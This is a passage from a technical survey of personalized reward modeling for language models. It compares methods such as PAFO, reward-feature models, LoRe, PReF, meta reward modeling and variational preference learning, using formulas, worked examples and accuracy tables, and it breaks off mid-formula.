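Pooling misrepresents small groups more than large ones. Suppose 85% of users prefer response 1 with 90% probability and the other 15% prefer it with 20% probability. The pooled probability is 79.5%, which is 10.5 points off for the majority and 59.5 points off for the minority. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the minority's error grows with the majority's share. The paper proposes a personalized reward model that learns a vector for each user.

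Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that this model and two other personalized ones still predicted rare preferences less accurately than common ones. The training loss is an average over all comparisons, so common preferences have the most influence on the parts of the model that users share. Zhao and colleagues wanted a Pareto improvement, which helps at least one group and harms none.

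Their method begins with a personalized reward model that uses both a learned vector for each user and examples of responses the user liked. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model on everyone's comparisons. The result mostly reflects common preferences and serves as the majority specialist.
2. Train a copy further on each minority group's comparisons alone, which gives a specialist for that group.
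3. Start the final model from a minority specialist and train it on everyone's comparisons, using the specialists as teachers.

In the last step, the teacher for each comparison is the specialist for that user's group. Let m_T be the teacher's margin, its score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and m_S the final model's margin. Training minimizes

α × Bradley–Terry loss + (1 − α) × cross-entropy between σ(m_T) and σ(m_S),

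where α sets the balance. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two probabilities are equal.

Suppose a minority user prefers a poem to a formal answer, and the minority specialist gives the poem a margin of 2, which makes the target probability 88%. The majority specialist might give the poem a margin of −1, or 27%, but its margins aren't used for this user's comparisons. A recorded choice shows only which response won, but the margin also shows how clear the preference is, according to a model trained on similar users. The final model doesn't need group labels after training.

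The tests used two sets of simulated users. The first had 100 PersonalLLM users, with settings that put nearly all of each user's weight on one of the ten reward models. Zhao and colleagues measured how common each user's preferences were by how often other users shared them, and labeled the bottom 15% a minority. The second set had 500 users, who each preferred one of Cheng and colleagues' five styles of answer. The academic style was preferred by 60% of users, the business style by 25%, and the other three by 5% each.

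| Model | PersonalLLM, common | PersonalLLM, rare | Five styles, common | Five styles, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| Personalized | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
| Personalized, extra weight on rare users | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| Minority specialist alone | 74.5% | 86.7% | 49.4% | 82.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

The pooled model does worse than guessing on the rare styles because it favors the academic and business answers that most users want. Ordinary personalization closes most of that gap. PAFO raises accuracy on rare preferences by about five more points in both datasets without lowering it for the majority, but still scores well below the specialist. Choosing the teacher by group seems to matter, since when Zhao and colleagues used the majority specialist as the only teacher, accuracy on rare preferences was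 71.3% and 69.6% in the two datasets, about the same as with ordinary personalization.

PAFO's accuracy also depends less on how much other users agree with a user's preference. On PersonalLLM, when agreement from other users was 10 points higher, accuracy was 7.7 points higher in the pooled model, 5.2 points higher in the personalized model and 4.2 points higher in PAFO.

PAFO's advantage over simply giving rare users more weight is less certain. The rare PersonalLLM group has 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five comparisons out of 300. The extra weight may also have been too small, since it multiplied the weight of rare users' comparisons by at most 1.3. The evidence from the five styles is stronger, because the extra weight lowered the majority's score by two points, while PAFO did not lower it.

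Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that their training moves the model in a direction that helps every group. The proof assumes that a group's specialist always assigns at least as much probability to the user's actual choice as the final model does. Specialists make mistakes, so this may not hold for every comparison.

Real people with rare preferences may not fare as badly. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalized reward model that sorts PRISM's participants into groups of 18 to 930 samples. Its accuracy was 65.3% averaged over samples and 65.2% averaged over groups, so it was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. But a small group may not have unusual tastes. Dong and colleagues looked for minorities more directly, by checking how often each user agreed with the majority vote. The five TL;DR workers agreed with it 81% to 87% of the time, while one of eight simulated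 PersonalLLM users agreed only 33% of the time. A pooled model predicted that simulated user's preferences poorly, a separate model for the user predicted them well, and a personalized model fell in between.

### People who fit no group

The three designs need different information about people, both in training and afterwards.

| Design | First reward-model stage | Later stage | Needed from a new user |
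|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Comparisons without user or group labels | Comparisons labeled by domain | A choice of domain |
| MiCRo | Comparisons without user or group labels | Comparisons with a written criterion | A written criterion |
| PAFO | Comparisons labeled by user | Comparisons labeled by user and group | Examples of responses they liked |

Cheng and colleagues' design is least useful to someone who fits none of its groups. For example, a manager who likes wit in business messages has to choose between the business model, the entertainment model and the general one.

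MiCRo can blend its heads using different weights, so it can represent a person whose tastes lie between those of several groups. But the weights are never negative, so if every head scores one response above another, every blend does too. A response also gets the same score for two people who describe what they want in the same words, even if their tastes differ.

PAFO can treat members of a group differently, because each user seen in training has a learned vector and a history. The teacher still pulls the predictions for each member toward those of the group's specialist. On PersonalLLM, the minority consists of users whom few others agree with, and they may not agree with one another either. All the test users had been seen in training. A new user would have no learned vector, so the model would have to rely on the history alone.

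A person's own comparisons may be a better guide to their preferences than any group label or description. Shen and colleagues also tried HyRe, an existing method that reweights the heads using 16 labeled comparisons for each criterion. It reached 89.7% on RPR, against 82.2% for the router that uses written criteria, although the 16 comparisons came from the test set, which may have inflated the result. On HelpSteer2 the two were nearly equal, at 78.8% and 78.3%. Using one person's comparisons in the same procedure would give that person their own weights on the shared heads, without assigning them to a group.

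## Shared reward features and a few weights per user

MiCRo learns its heads from comparisons that do not record who made them. Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead propose learning the shared parts of a reward model from comparisons labeled by user. Their reward-feature model describes each response with a short list of numbers, the reward features, which are the same for everyone. A second list, the user weights, represents how much one person values each feature, so adding a new user requires only a new list of weights.

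### Learning the features, then the weights

Write φ(x, y) for the list of d features of response y to prompt x, and w_u for the weights of user u. The score is the weighted sum

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

and the Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a probability:

P(user u prefers y to y′ | x) = σ(w_u · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))).

Suppose there are two features, which we call correctness and formality, although learned features have no names. Response 1 is 0.5 higher than response 2 in correctness and 1 lower in formality, so the feature difference is (0.5, −1). Ana's weights are (2, 0.5) and Ben's are (2, 2).

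- For Ana, response 1 leads by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability that she prefers it is σ(0.5) = 0.62.
- For Ben, it leads by 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1, and the probability is σ(−1) = 0.27.

In the first stage, training adjusts the features and the weights of all seen users together to minimize

− sum over comparisons of log σ(w_u · (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻))),

where u is the person who made the comparison. The features come from a language model that outputs d numbers instead of a single score. Users do not have to explain their criteria, or even know what they are.

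The second stage, adaptation, minimizes the same loss on a new user's comparisons by changing only that user's weights. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting two-way outcomes. For each comparison, a step of gradient descent adds

α (1 − p) (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻))

to the weights, where p is the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice and α is the step size. Choosing a response therefore raises the weights on features it has more of, and a choice that the model thought unlikely changes the weights most.

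The adaptation loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The first stage's loss is not convex because it multiplies two unknowns. If a weight times a feature should equal 1, both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are perfect solutions, but their midpoint, (0, 0), is not. Barreto and colleagues accept harder training to make adaptation easy, since developers have plenty of data and computing power while a new user will answer only a few questions.

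But a convex loss doesn't guarantee good weights from so little data. With 32 weights and ten comparisons, many sets of weights will usually fit all ten choices, and doubling any of these sets lowers the loss further. The result then depends on where the weights start and when training stops.

A model with too few features cannot express how users differ, while one with too many can effectively become a separate reward model for each user in the training data, with features that are of little use for new users.

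Barreto and colleagues give several reasons for using a weighted sum instead of something more complicated, including that it is easier to interpret. Their main reason is that existing methods can steer a language model toward any weighted mix of features, with the weights supplied when the model is used. A chatbot could therefore adjust its answers to a new user's weights without being retrained.

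### No separate feature for quality

This model does not isolate the shared quality signal, and the same scores can be split into shared and individual parts in many ways. For Ana and Ben, the shared part could be 2 × correctness, which both users weight equally, or the score from their average weights, (2, 1.25), which includes some formality.

The features themselves are also partly arbitrary. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out that multiplying the features by any invertible matrix changes no prediction if the weights undo the change. For example, we can replace correctness and formality by their sum and their difference:

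| | Correctness, formality | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 minus response 2 | 0.5, −1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Ana's weights | 2, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 |
| Ben's weights | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Lead of response 1 for Ana | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead of response 1 for Ben | −1 | −1 |

The comparisons fit both versions equally well, but in the second version Ana and Ben weight every feature differently. They still agree about any two responses that differ only in correctness. They therefore share a direction in the space of features, a combination that both weight alike, which need not match any single feature. A large population may share no such direction. If users' weights differ in every direction, no two responses with different features have the same lead for everyone.

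The 2018 model of Xu and colleagues has the same linear form as the reward-feature model, but unlike that model, it keeps a separate list of common weights and penalizes each user's departures from them. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding handmade features to the reward-feature model for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. If developers gave such a feature the same fixed weight for everyone, it would be a quality signal by definition, but their paper doesn't test this.

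A user's weight on correctness could become negative unless it is fixed. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalization may reinforce existing opinions and create echo chambers. As one safeguard, they mention using the reward model only to choose among responses that a language model has already written. If all of those responses are factual and ethical, the choice mostly affects matters such as style.

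### Tests on simulated users

The main experiments used UltraFeedback and Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google. Barreto and colleagues wrote 13 formulas that measure properties of a response:

- its length, average sentence length and average word length
- how much of it consists of vowels, punctuation, alliteration, adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns
- what share of its words repeat words in the prompt, are synonyms of them or are antonyms of them.

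Each simulated user gives every property a weight of +1 (like) or −1 (dislike) and always picks the response with the higher total. This allows 8,192 different users. By default, each user has a 70% chance of liking each property, so two users disagree about a given property 42% of the time. No property is good in itself or sure to please everyone, so the experiments test whether the model can learn how people differ, but not whether it can find a common standard of quality. The model has no access to the 13 formulas and has to learn its own features.

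Barreto and colleagues trained the model on 60 simulated users with about 3,200 comparisons each, far more than a PRISM participant supplies, and then adapted it to 500 new users. With 32 learned features, its accuracy on held-out prompts was as follows:

| Comparisons from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 79.0% |

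A pooled reward model reached 62.6%, so a new user who supplies only five comparisons would be better off with it. One likely reason is that the adaptation loss includes no information about other users' weights. Most users in this population like each property, so a sensible first guess would be that a newcomer does too. The figure for 30 comparisons is less certain than the others, with a 99% confidence interval of ±7.9 points.

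The new users care about the same 13 properties as the training users, but in different combinations. A user who cared about a property outside this set would be a harder test.

Barreto and colleagues also varied how alike the users were. The pooled model did better when users agreed more, while the accuracy of reward-feature models with at least 32 features hardly changed. When the training users came from a different population than the new users, both models lost accuracy, but the pooled model lost much more. The paper also gives an error bound that depends on the numbers of users and comparisons.

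### Other ways to use ten comparisons

The next table compares methods that had ten comparisons from each new user, apart from the pooled model, which uses none.

| Method | What changes for a new user | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | Nothing | 62.6% |
| Pooled reward model with a new last layer | 1,024 weights | 62.9% |
| Small network with 3 hidden layers | The network and the user weights | 55.4% |
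| Small network with 5 hidden layers | The network and the user weights | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o | Ten examples in the prompt | About 50% |
| Reward-feature model | 32 weights | 70.5% |

Refitting the last layer of the pooled model gained almost nothing. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without knowing who made each comparison do not capture how people differ. But the refitted layer has 1,024 weights, 32 times as many as the reward-feature model, and ten comparisons may be too few to fit them. The small networks, based on an earlier proposal, have a similar problem and reached only 57.1% and 56.2% even with 100 comparisons per user.

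The two large language models, both from 2024, did no better than guessing. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models did not use the examples and instead applied a general standard of response quality, which has little to do with vowels or adverbs. A further test supports this. For a simulated user who always prefers the response that GPT-4 rated more helpful, Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten. GPT-4o was right 63.9% of the time with ten.

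The prompt may partly explain this result. It requests an impartial judgment of quality, with the instruction to "be as objective as possible," and presents the ten choices as examples of the task. It doesn't mention that one person made all ten choices, or that the model should predict that person's next one. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a language model could personalize if asked to, and current models are much more capable than these two.

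Barreto and colleagues also compared their model with variational preference learning, which uses a neural network to infer a user's preferences from past choices. The test used four simulated users, all of whom had appeared in training. Their choices followed GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The two methods were practically tied, at 61.6% for the reward-feature model and 61.5% for variational preference learning, though the test procedures differed slightly.

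### Choosing responses, and reward models as users

Barreto and colleagues also tested whether their reward model leads to better responses. They used best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. Two larger Gemma models wrote 20 responses each to every test prompt. The pooled model and the reward-feature model, adapted with 30 comparisons, each picked a response, and the simulated user's formula determined which pick was better. The reward-feature model won more often, and its share of wins grew with the number of responses to choose from. This is evidence that its predictions carry over to responses from other language models, but not that human readers would prefer its picks, because the judge was the same kind of formula that had labeled the training data.

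Another experiment used existing reward models as the users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. In each round, Barreto and colleagues trained on all but one user, then adapted to the one left out using 50 comparisons. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the pooled model and the refitted last layer.

This test favors personalization because it includes only pairs on which the eight reward models split 5–3 or 4–4, so no single answer can satisfy more than 62.5% of the users. On ordinary pairs, where reward models mostly agree, the advantage would probably be smaller. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, whose tastes should vary more than those of reward models trained on many people, but they did not test this.

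### LoRe: weights that sum to one

Two other groups arrived at nearly the same design at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a frozen reward model that describes each response with 4,096 numbers. It learns a matrix that condenses these into a few features, and chooses the number of features, from 2 to 50, by cross-validation. With five features and 1,000 users, training fits only about 25,500 numbers. The loss is averaged over each user's comparisons and then summed over users, so each user counts equally regardless of how many comparisons they made.

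Each user's weights in LoRe must be non-negative and sum to 1, like the weights on MiCRo's heads. This has a consequence for the shared quality signal that the paper doesn't discuss. If we add the same function g to every feature, each user's score rises by exactly g:

Σ_k w_uk (φ_k + g) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k + g.

Whatever the features have in common therefore has the same weight for every user, which ordinary reward features do not guarantee. The split between shared quality and individual preferences is still not unique.

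The restriction also limits which users the model can represent. It can give Ana and Ben their exact scores by using Ana's score as one feature and Ben's as the other. It can then represent anyone whose taste lies between theirs by blending the two, but it would need more features for someone who cares about formality even more than Ben does, or who dislikes it.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated PersonalLLM users. They trained it on 1,000 users with 45 comparisons each, then adapted it to 1,000 new users with nine comparisons each. The table shows accuracy for the new users.

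| Simulated users | Pooled reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all weight on one of the ten reward models | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Somewhat more mixed | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| Most mixed | 93.1% | 96.1% |

These conditions suit LoRe unusually well. PersonalLLM simulates each user's preferences as a blend of ten scores, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, which is the form LoRe assumes. The comparisons are also easy, because each one is between the user's highest-scored and lowest-scored of eight responses.

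The results may help explain why refitting the last layer failed in Barreto and colleagues' experiment. LoRe also uses the frozen features of a reward model trained without user labels, and it predicts new users well from nine comparisons. Such features can evidently contain information about how users differ, at least in PersonalLLM. The refitted layer may have lacked the intermediate step of using comparisons from many labeled users to reduce thousands of numbers to a few.

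### PReF: a better start and better questions

Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF, for personalization via reward factorization. It deals with the difficulty that the first stage isn't convex, so the outcome can depend on the random numbers that training starts from. They arrange the comparisons in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and then proceed in three steps:

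1. Approximate the table by a product of two much smaller ones, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. One of these holds initial user weights and the other holds initial feature differences.
2. Train a language model to reproduce those feature differences from the text of the responses.
3. Refine the features and weights together with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty on the squared weights.

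When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random weights instead, results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users. Leaving out the penalty also made results less stable. The penalty keeps the weights from growing too large, but it doesn't make any particular feature represent quality, because rotating the features and weights together leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. For a new user, it pulls the weights toward zero, where all responses get the same score, rather than toward what most people like.

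The first step works best if many users judge the same pairs, but few datasets provide this. PRISM's participants each had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, based on their survey profiles, and judge each pair as 50 different people. They also created a dataset of 84 simulated users who each preferred responses with two traits, such as being concise and formal. GPT-4 labeled the main directions in the learned features by examining the responses that scored highest and lowest along them. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal," so the features recovered some of the traits that the researchers had built in. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many comparisons to do as well as PReF.

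PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. If δ is the difference between the features of two responses, the pair's uncertainty score is

√(δᵀ H⁻¹ δ), with H = βI + Σ_s p_s (1 − p_s) δ_s δ_sᵀ.

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, p_s is the model's current probability for question s, I is the identity matrix and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β = 1 and the user has answered four questions about responses that differed by 1 in correctness and not at all in formality, with probabilities near 50%. Each answer adds 0.25 to the correctness entry of H, raising it from 1 to 2 in total, while the formality entry stays at 1. Another pair like these would score 0.71, but a pair that differs by 1 in formality alone would score 1, so PReF's next question is about formality. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 chosen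 at random.

### Meta Reward Modeling: a learned starting point

Neither LoRe nor PReF uses the weights of seen users as a first guess about a new one. Cai and colleagues do something close to this in Meta Reward Modeling, which learns one set of starting weights, w₀, for everybody. It is based on model-agnostic meta-learning, a general method for finding a starting point from which a model can adapt quickly. Each round of training imitates the arrival of new users:

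1. Take two seen users and give both the weights w₀.
2. Adapt each user's weights with one step of gradient descent on a tenth of that user's comparisons.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the other nine tenths.
4. Adjust w₀ and the features to reduce that loss.

The starting point matters. Suppose w₀ is (2, 1.25), the average of Ana's and Ben's weights, and Ana arrives as a new user and picks response 1. The model gave this choice a probability of σ(−0.25) = 0.44. With a step size of 1, adaptation adds 0.56 × (0.5, −1), and the weights become (2.28, 0.69), which is close to Ana's true weights of (2, 0.5). Starting from zero, the same choice would produce (0.25, −0.5), where the negative weight wrongly implies that Ana dislikes formality.

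For a user who has supplied no comparisons, the model can use the score w₀ · φ. Each user's score differs from this by (w_u − w₀) · φ. This makes w₀ · φ the closest these designs come to an explicit shared quality signal. But w₀ is trained to adapt well, so it may not represent the average taste or a standard that everyone accepts. Lee and colleagues also learn shared features, but infer a new user's weights from a probability distribution.

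Meta Reward Modeling also gives more influence to users whom the model serves badly. In step 4, it multiplies each user's loss L by

σ((L − τ) / γ),

where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users from the easier half, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the multiplier changes. If the two users have losses of 0.4 and 0.9 and the threshold is halfway between them, at 0.65, the multipliers are 0.38 and 0.62. PAFO gives special treatment to users with rare preferences, whereas this method looks only at the loss. A high loss can mean that a user has unusual tastes, but it can also mean that the user answers inconsistently, in which case the extra weight goes to noise.

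Each round has only two users, so a user counts as "hard" if they are harder than the other one. Cai and colleagues tried larger rounds. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users rose as rounds grew to eight users and then fell, while overall accuracy declined steadily.

Meta-learning the starting point seems to matter more than emphasizing hard users. On PRISM, accuracy for unseen users was 64.9% with both, 63.1% without meta-learning, and 64.5% without the emphasis. For the worst-served tenth of unseen users, the emphasis raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is within the variation between random splits of the data. Chance alone could also produce accuracies this low. If the model had a 65% chance of being right on every comparison, and each user had nine test comparisons, the worst-served tenth would still average about 37%.

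The model in these tests had two features, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. Rescaling a user's scores doesn't change their order, so a single number, the angle of the user's two weights, determines every choice the model predicts for that person. People surely differ in more ways than that, but a handful of comparisons from each may not be enough to learn these differences.

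## Inferring a user's preferences as a probability distribution

A reward-feature model has to fit each new user's weights by gradient descent. An encoder can replace this step. It is a neural network that takes a user's comparisons and outputs a description of the user in a single pass. If the description is a probability distribution, it can also express how certain the model is about the user. Lee and colleagues found that two models with encoders took 0.2 and 0.6 milliseconds per user, while three models that use gradient descent took 83 to 114 milliseconds. These times exclude the language model's processing of the comparisons, which every model needs.

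### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a vector z whose exact value is uncertain. Their model has two parts:

- **Encoder.** A language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. A small network combines the lists for the preferred and rejected responses in each comparison, and another layer combines the results from all the user's comparisons. The output is a mean m and a variance v for every entry of z.
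- **Decoder.** Another network takes a new prompt and response, plus a z drawn at random from the user's distribution, and outputs the score r(x, y, z).

The Bradley–Terry formula turns differences between these scores into probabilities, as usual. Training adjusts both parts together to minimize

Loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) + β × average divergence from the prior.

The prior is a fixed distribution that represents a user about whom nothing is known, normally with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. The divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one entry is

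½ (m² + v − 1 − log v).

The penalty is zero when the mean m is 0 and the variance v is 1, and it is 0.82 when m is 1 and v is 0.25. It stops the encoder from giving each training user an arbitrary location far from everyone else's. If the encoder did that, the decoder would work poorly for new users.

This model has no separate shared quality signal. The decoder can learn that everybody prefers coherent answers, but it stores this in the same network that handles individual tastes.

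Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on simulated users. In one dataset, built from UltraFeedback, one type of user prefers the response that GPT-4 rated more helpful and the other type prefers the more honest one. The researchers kept only pairs on which the two types disagree, so a pooled model cannot do better than guessing. With eight comparisons from each user, variational preference learning reached 74.8% accuracy using GPT-2 and 76.4% using Llama 2 7B. It also beat the pooled model by eight points in the test with four types of user, where the reward-feature model practically tied with it. It still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers they gave the encoder.

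These tests were fairly easy. The eight comparisons always came from a fixed pool of 100, or only 16 for Llama 2, so the encoder may simply have learned which answers go with which type of user. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge the fixed pool as a limitation.

The distribution also mattered less than the method's name suggests. Poddar and colleagues list a penalty weight β of 0 for the UltraFeedback experiments, so nothing kept the encoder from shrinking the variances. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a later implementation that sets the variance to zero during evaluation, leaving only the mean. The variance was more useful for choosing questions. In a simulated navigation task, Poddar and colleagues picked the questions whose answers were expected to reveal the most about z, and needed only half as many to reach the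 same performance.

### How posterior collapse arises

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that variational preference learning can fail through posterior collapse, a known problem in similar neural networks. The posterior is the distribution that the encoder outputs for a user. Collapse develops roughly as follows:

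1. Early in training, the encoder cannot yet extract a person's tastes from long and ambiguous texts, so z is mostly noise.
2. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict the choices that most users would make. It can lower its loss by learning a pooled score and giving z little influence.
3. Once z has little influence, a more informative z no longer improves the predictions, but it still incurs the penalty. Training therefore pushes every mean toward 0 and every variance toward 1.
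4. All users now have the same distribution. Since z contains no information about them, the decoder has no reason to start using it, and the model is a pooled reward model.

Kim and Kim observed this drift in their training runs. The means and variances varied at first, then settled close to the prior. After that, replacing a user's z with random noise barely changed the predictions.

A large β can cause collapse by penalizing any informative z too heavily, but that can't be the main cause here. If two entries of z separate four types of user, with means of +1 or −1 and standard deviations of 0.3, the divergence is about 2.5. Kim and Kim set β to 3 × 10⁻⁶ in their main experiments, so the penalty would be less than 0.00001, and even a tiny improvement in prediction would outweigh it. The collapsed models apparently got stuck in a poor solution.

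Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, help explain why a useful z can be hard to learn. They consider two equally common types of user, one of whom always picks the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. A comparison reveals the user's type only if the two types disagree about it. If the correlation between helpfulness and honesty is ρ, the best possible guess from one comparison is wrong with probability

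1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π).

The error is zero when ρ = −1, because the types disagree about every pair. When ρ = 0.7, they disagree about only 25% of pairs and the error is 37%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. More comparisons help, since eight independent ones would include at least one informative pair 90% of the time. But the encoder first has to learn which pairs are informative, and most pairs in its training data are not.

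Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this with a related model that averages the encoded comparisons into a single vector instead of inferring a distribution. The model adapted much less well when the types disagreed about only half of the training pairs than when they disagreed about three quarters or all of them. Poddar and colleagues had removed every pair on which the types agreed, which made the user vector unusually easy to learn.

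### Reversing a user's choices

Kim and Kim compared working encoders with collapsed ones. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with the opposite choices. In a small dataset about pets, a working encoder gave the imaginary user a mean of nearly −m, where m is the real user's mean, and about the same variance. A collapsed encoder gave both users the same mean and variance, so its output did not depend on their choices.

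An opposite mean makes sense. In the reward-feature model, reversing all of a user's choices reverses the weights that fit them best. The variance should stay the same because the imaginary user supplies just as much evidence. Kim and Kim turned this pattern into an extra training loss:

guidance loss = ½ (1 + cos(m, m′)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(l, l′)).

Here m and m′ are the means for the real and imaginary users, l and l′ are the logarithms of the corresponding variances, and η is 0.1. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If m = (1, 2), the first term is 1 for m′ = (1, 2), 0.1 for m′ = (−2, −1) and 0 for m′ = (−1, −2).

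The guidance loss does not guarantee that the encoder will distinguish between real users. Suppose the encoder detects only whether someone prefers coherent answers to incoherent ones. Every real user does, so they all get the same mean, and every imaginary user gets the opposite mean. The first term is then zero, although z contains nothing about individual taste. This could not happen with the pets data, where the encoder's comparisons were all between dogs and cats, so reversing a dog lover's choices produces a cat lover, the other type of real user. With chatbot answers, the reversed user also prefers incoherent and false answers, which few real users do.

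Swap-guided preference learning has two further parts. One is a flow, a series of transformations that bends the encoder's simple bell-shaped distribution into a more complicated one. Each step computes

new z = shift(z, c_d) + scale(z, c_s) × z,

where c is an additional output of the encoder, c′ is the same output for the imaginary user, and

c_d = ½ (c − c′), c_s = ½ (c + c′).

If c = (3, 1) and c′ = (−1, 1), then c_d = (2, 0) and c_s = (1, 1). Swapping the choices changes the sign of c_d but does not change c_s. So the direction of the user's choices affects the shift, and information that doesn't depend on it affects the scale.

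The other part changes how the decoder uses z. Poddar and colleagues' decoder takes z as an additional input, while the new one uses z to rescale and shift the numbers that represent a response.

### Results with simulated groups

To measure collapse, Kim and Kim counted the active entries of the user vector, those whose mean varies noticeably between users. The next table gives pairwise accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the share of active entries in parentheses where Kim and Kim report it. The user types are the same as in Poddar and colleagues' tests.

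| Simulated users | Pooled | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% (88%) | 63.3% (93%) |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% (91%) | 63.7% (97%) |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% (0%) | 61.6% (82%) |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% (0%) | 62.2% (96%) |

With four types, the older method collapsed completely and did no better than the pooled model. The swap-guided model did not collapse and gained four to five points. It also stayed active at all three values of β that Kim and Kim tried.

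Preventing collapse is not enough for personalization, though. With two types, about 90% of the older model's entries were active, but its accuracy was almost the same as the pooled model's. Its user vectors may have recorded something irrelevant, such as the topics of the comparisons, or the decoder may have made little use of them. The swap-guided model gained only about one point in this test. The pooled model's 62% accuracy shows that these data include pairs on which the types agree, so the results cannot be compared with the 75% that Poddar and colleagues reported.

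The guidance loss seems to matter less than the flow. With the 8B model and four types, the model still collapsed with the guidance loss alone, and its accuracy was 57.2%. With the flow alone, accuracy was 59.1%, and adding either the guidance loss or the new decoder raised it to 62.1%. With the 3B model, however, removing only the guidance loss lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices, the 3B model's accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.4%. But its advantage over the pooled model shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2 when each user supplied only two to four comparisons. Every test user belonged to one of the types in the training data, so the experiments measure how well the encoder recognizes a few known types. Real people may not fall into such types.

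### Borrowing from other users

Collapse is a particular risk in federated learning, where each user's comparisons stay on their own device. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard prior with a weighted mixture of other users' distributions. Under this prior, a user can differ from the overall average with little penalty if some other users are similar. The method also caps the variances and pulls each user's z toward one of two anchor points, one for each cluster of users.

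The experiment used ten simulated users for training, half of whom wanted helpful answers and half harmless ones, and ten new users of the same kinds for testing. GPT-4o judged the resulting chatbot's answers against those of an untuned model. For the new users who wanted helpful answers, the method's answers won 63.2% of the time, compared with 49.3% for plain variational preference learning.

The paper's formula does not seem able to produce this gain. Its user-specific term changes the odds of choosing the first response over the second by the same amount, whatever the responses contain. Such a term can represent position bias, as in Xu and colleagues' model of crowdsourcing, but not a preference for helpful answers.

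### Variational Reward Factorization

Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization combines an encoder with shared reward features. Like LoRe, it gives each user non-negative weights that sum to 1, but it computes them from a distribution. These weights enter the score directly, whereas the decoder in variational preference learning can produce scores that don't depend on z. The model can still reduce to a pooled model if all users get the same weights or all features become alike.

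The calculation has three steps. The encoder first turns each comparison i into a mean m_i and variance v_i for every entry of the user vector. It uses the average of the two responses' representations, which reflects their content, and the difference between them, which reflects the direction of the choice. A product of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) then combines the comparisons:

1/v_u = Σ_i 1/v_i, and m_u = v_u × Σ_i m_i/v_i.

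Comparisons with a lower variance get more weight. Suppose two comparisons have means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.25 and 1. The inverse variances are 4 and 1, so the combined variance is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2 and the combined mean is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6.

Next, the model matches the user to a set of shared bases. Each basis is also a Gaussian and belongs to one reward feature. The squared Wasserstein distance between the user and basis k is

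W_k = average over entries of [(m_u − m_k)² + (s_u − s_k)²],

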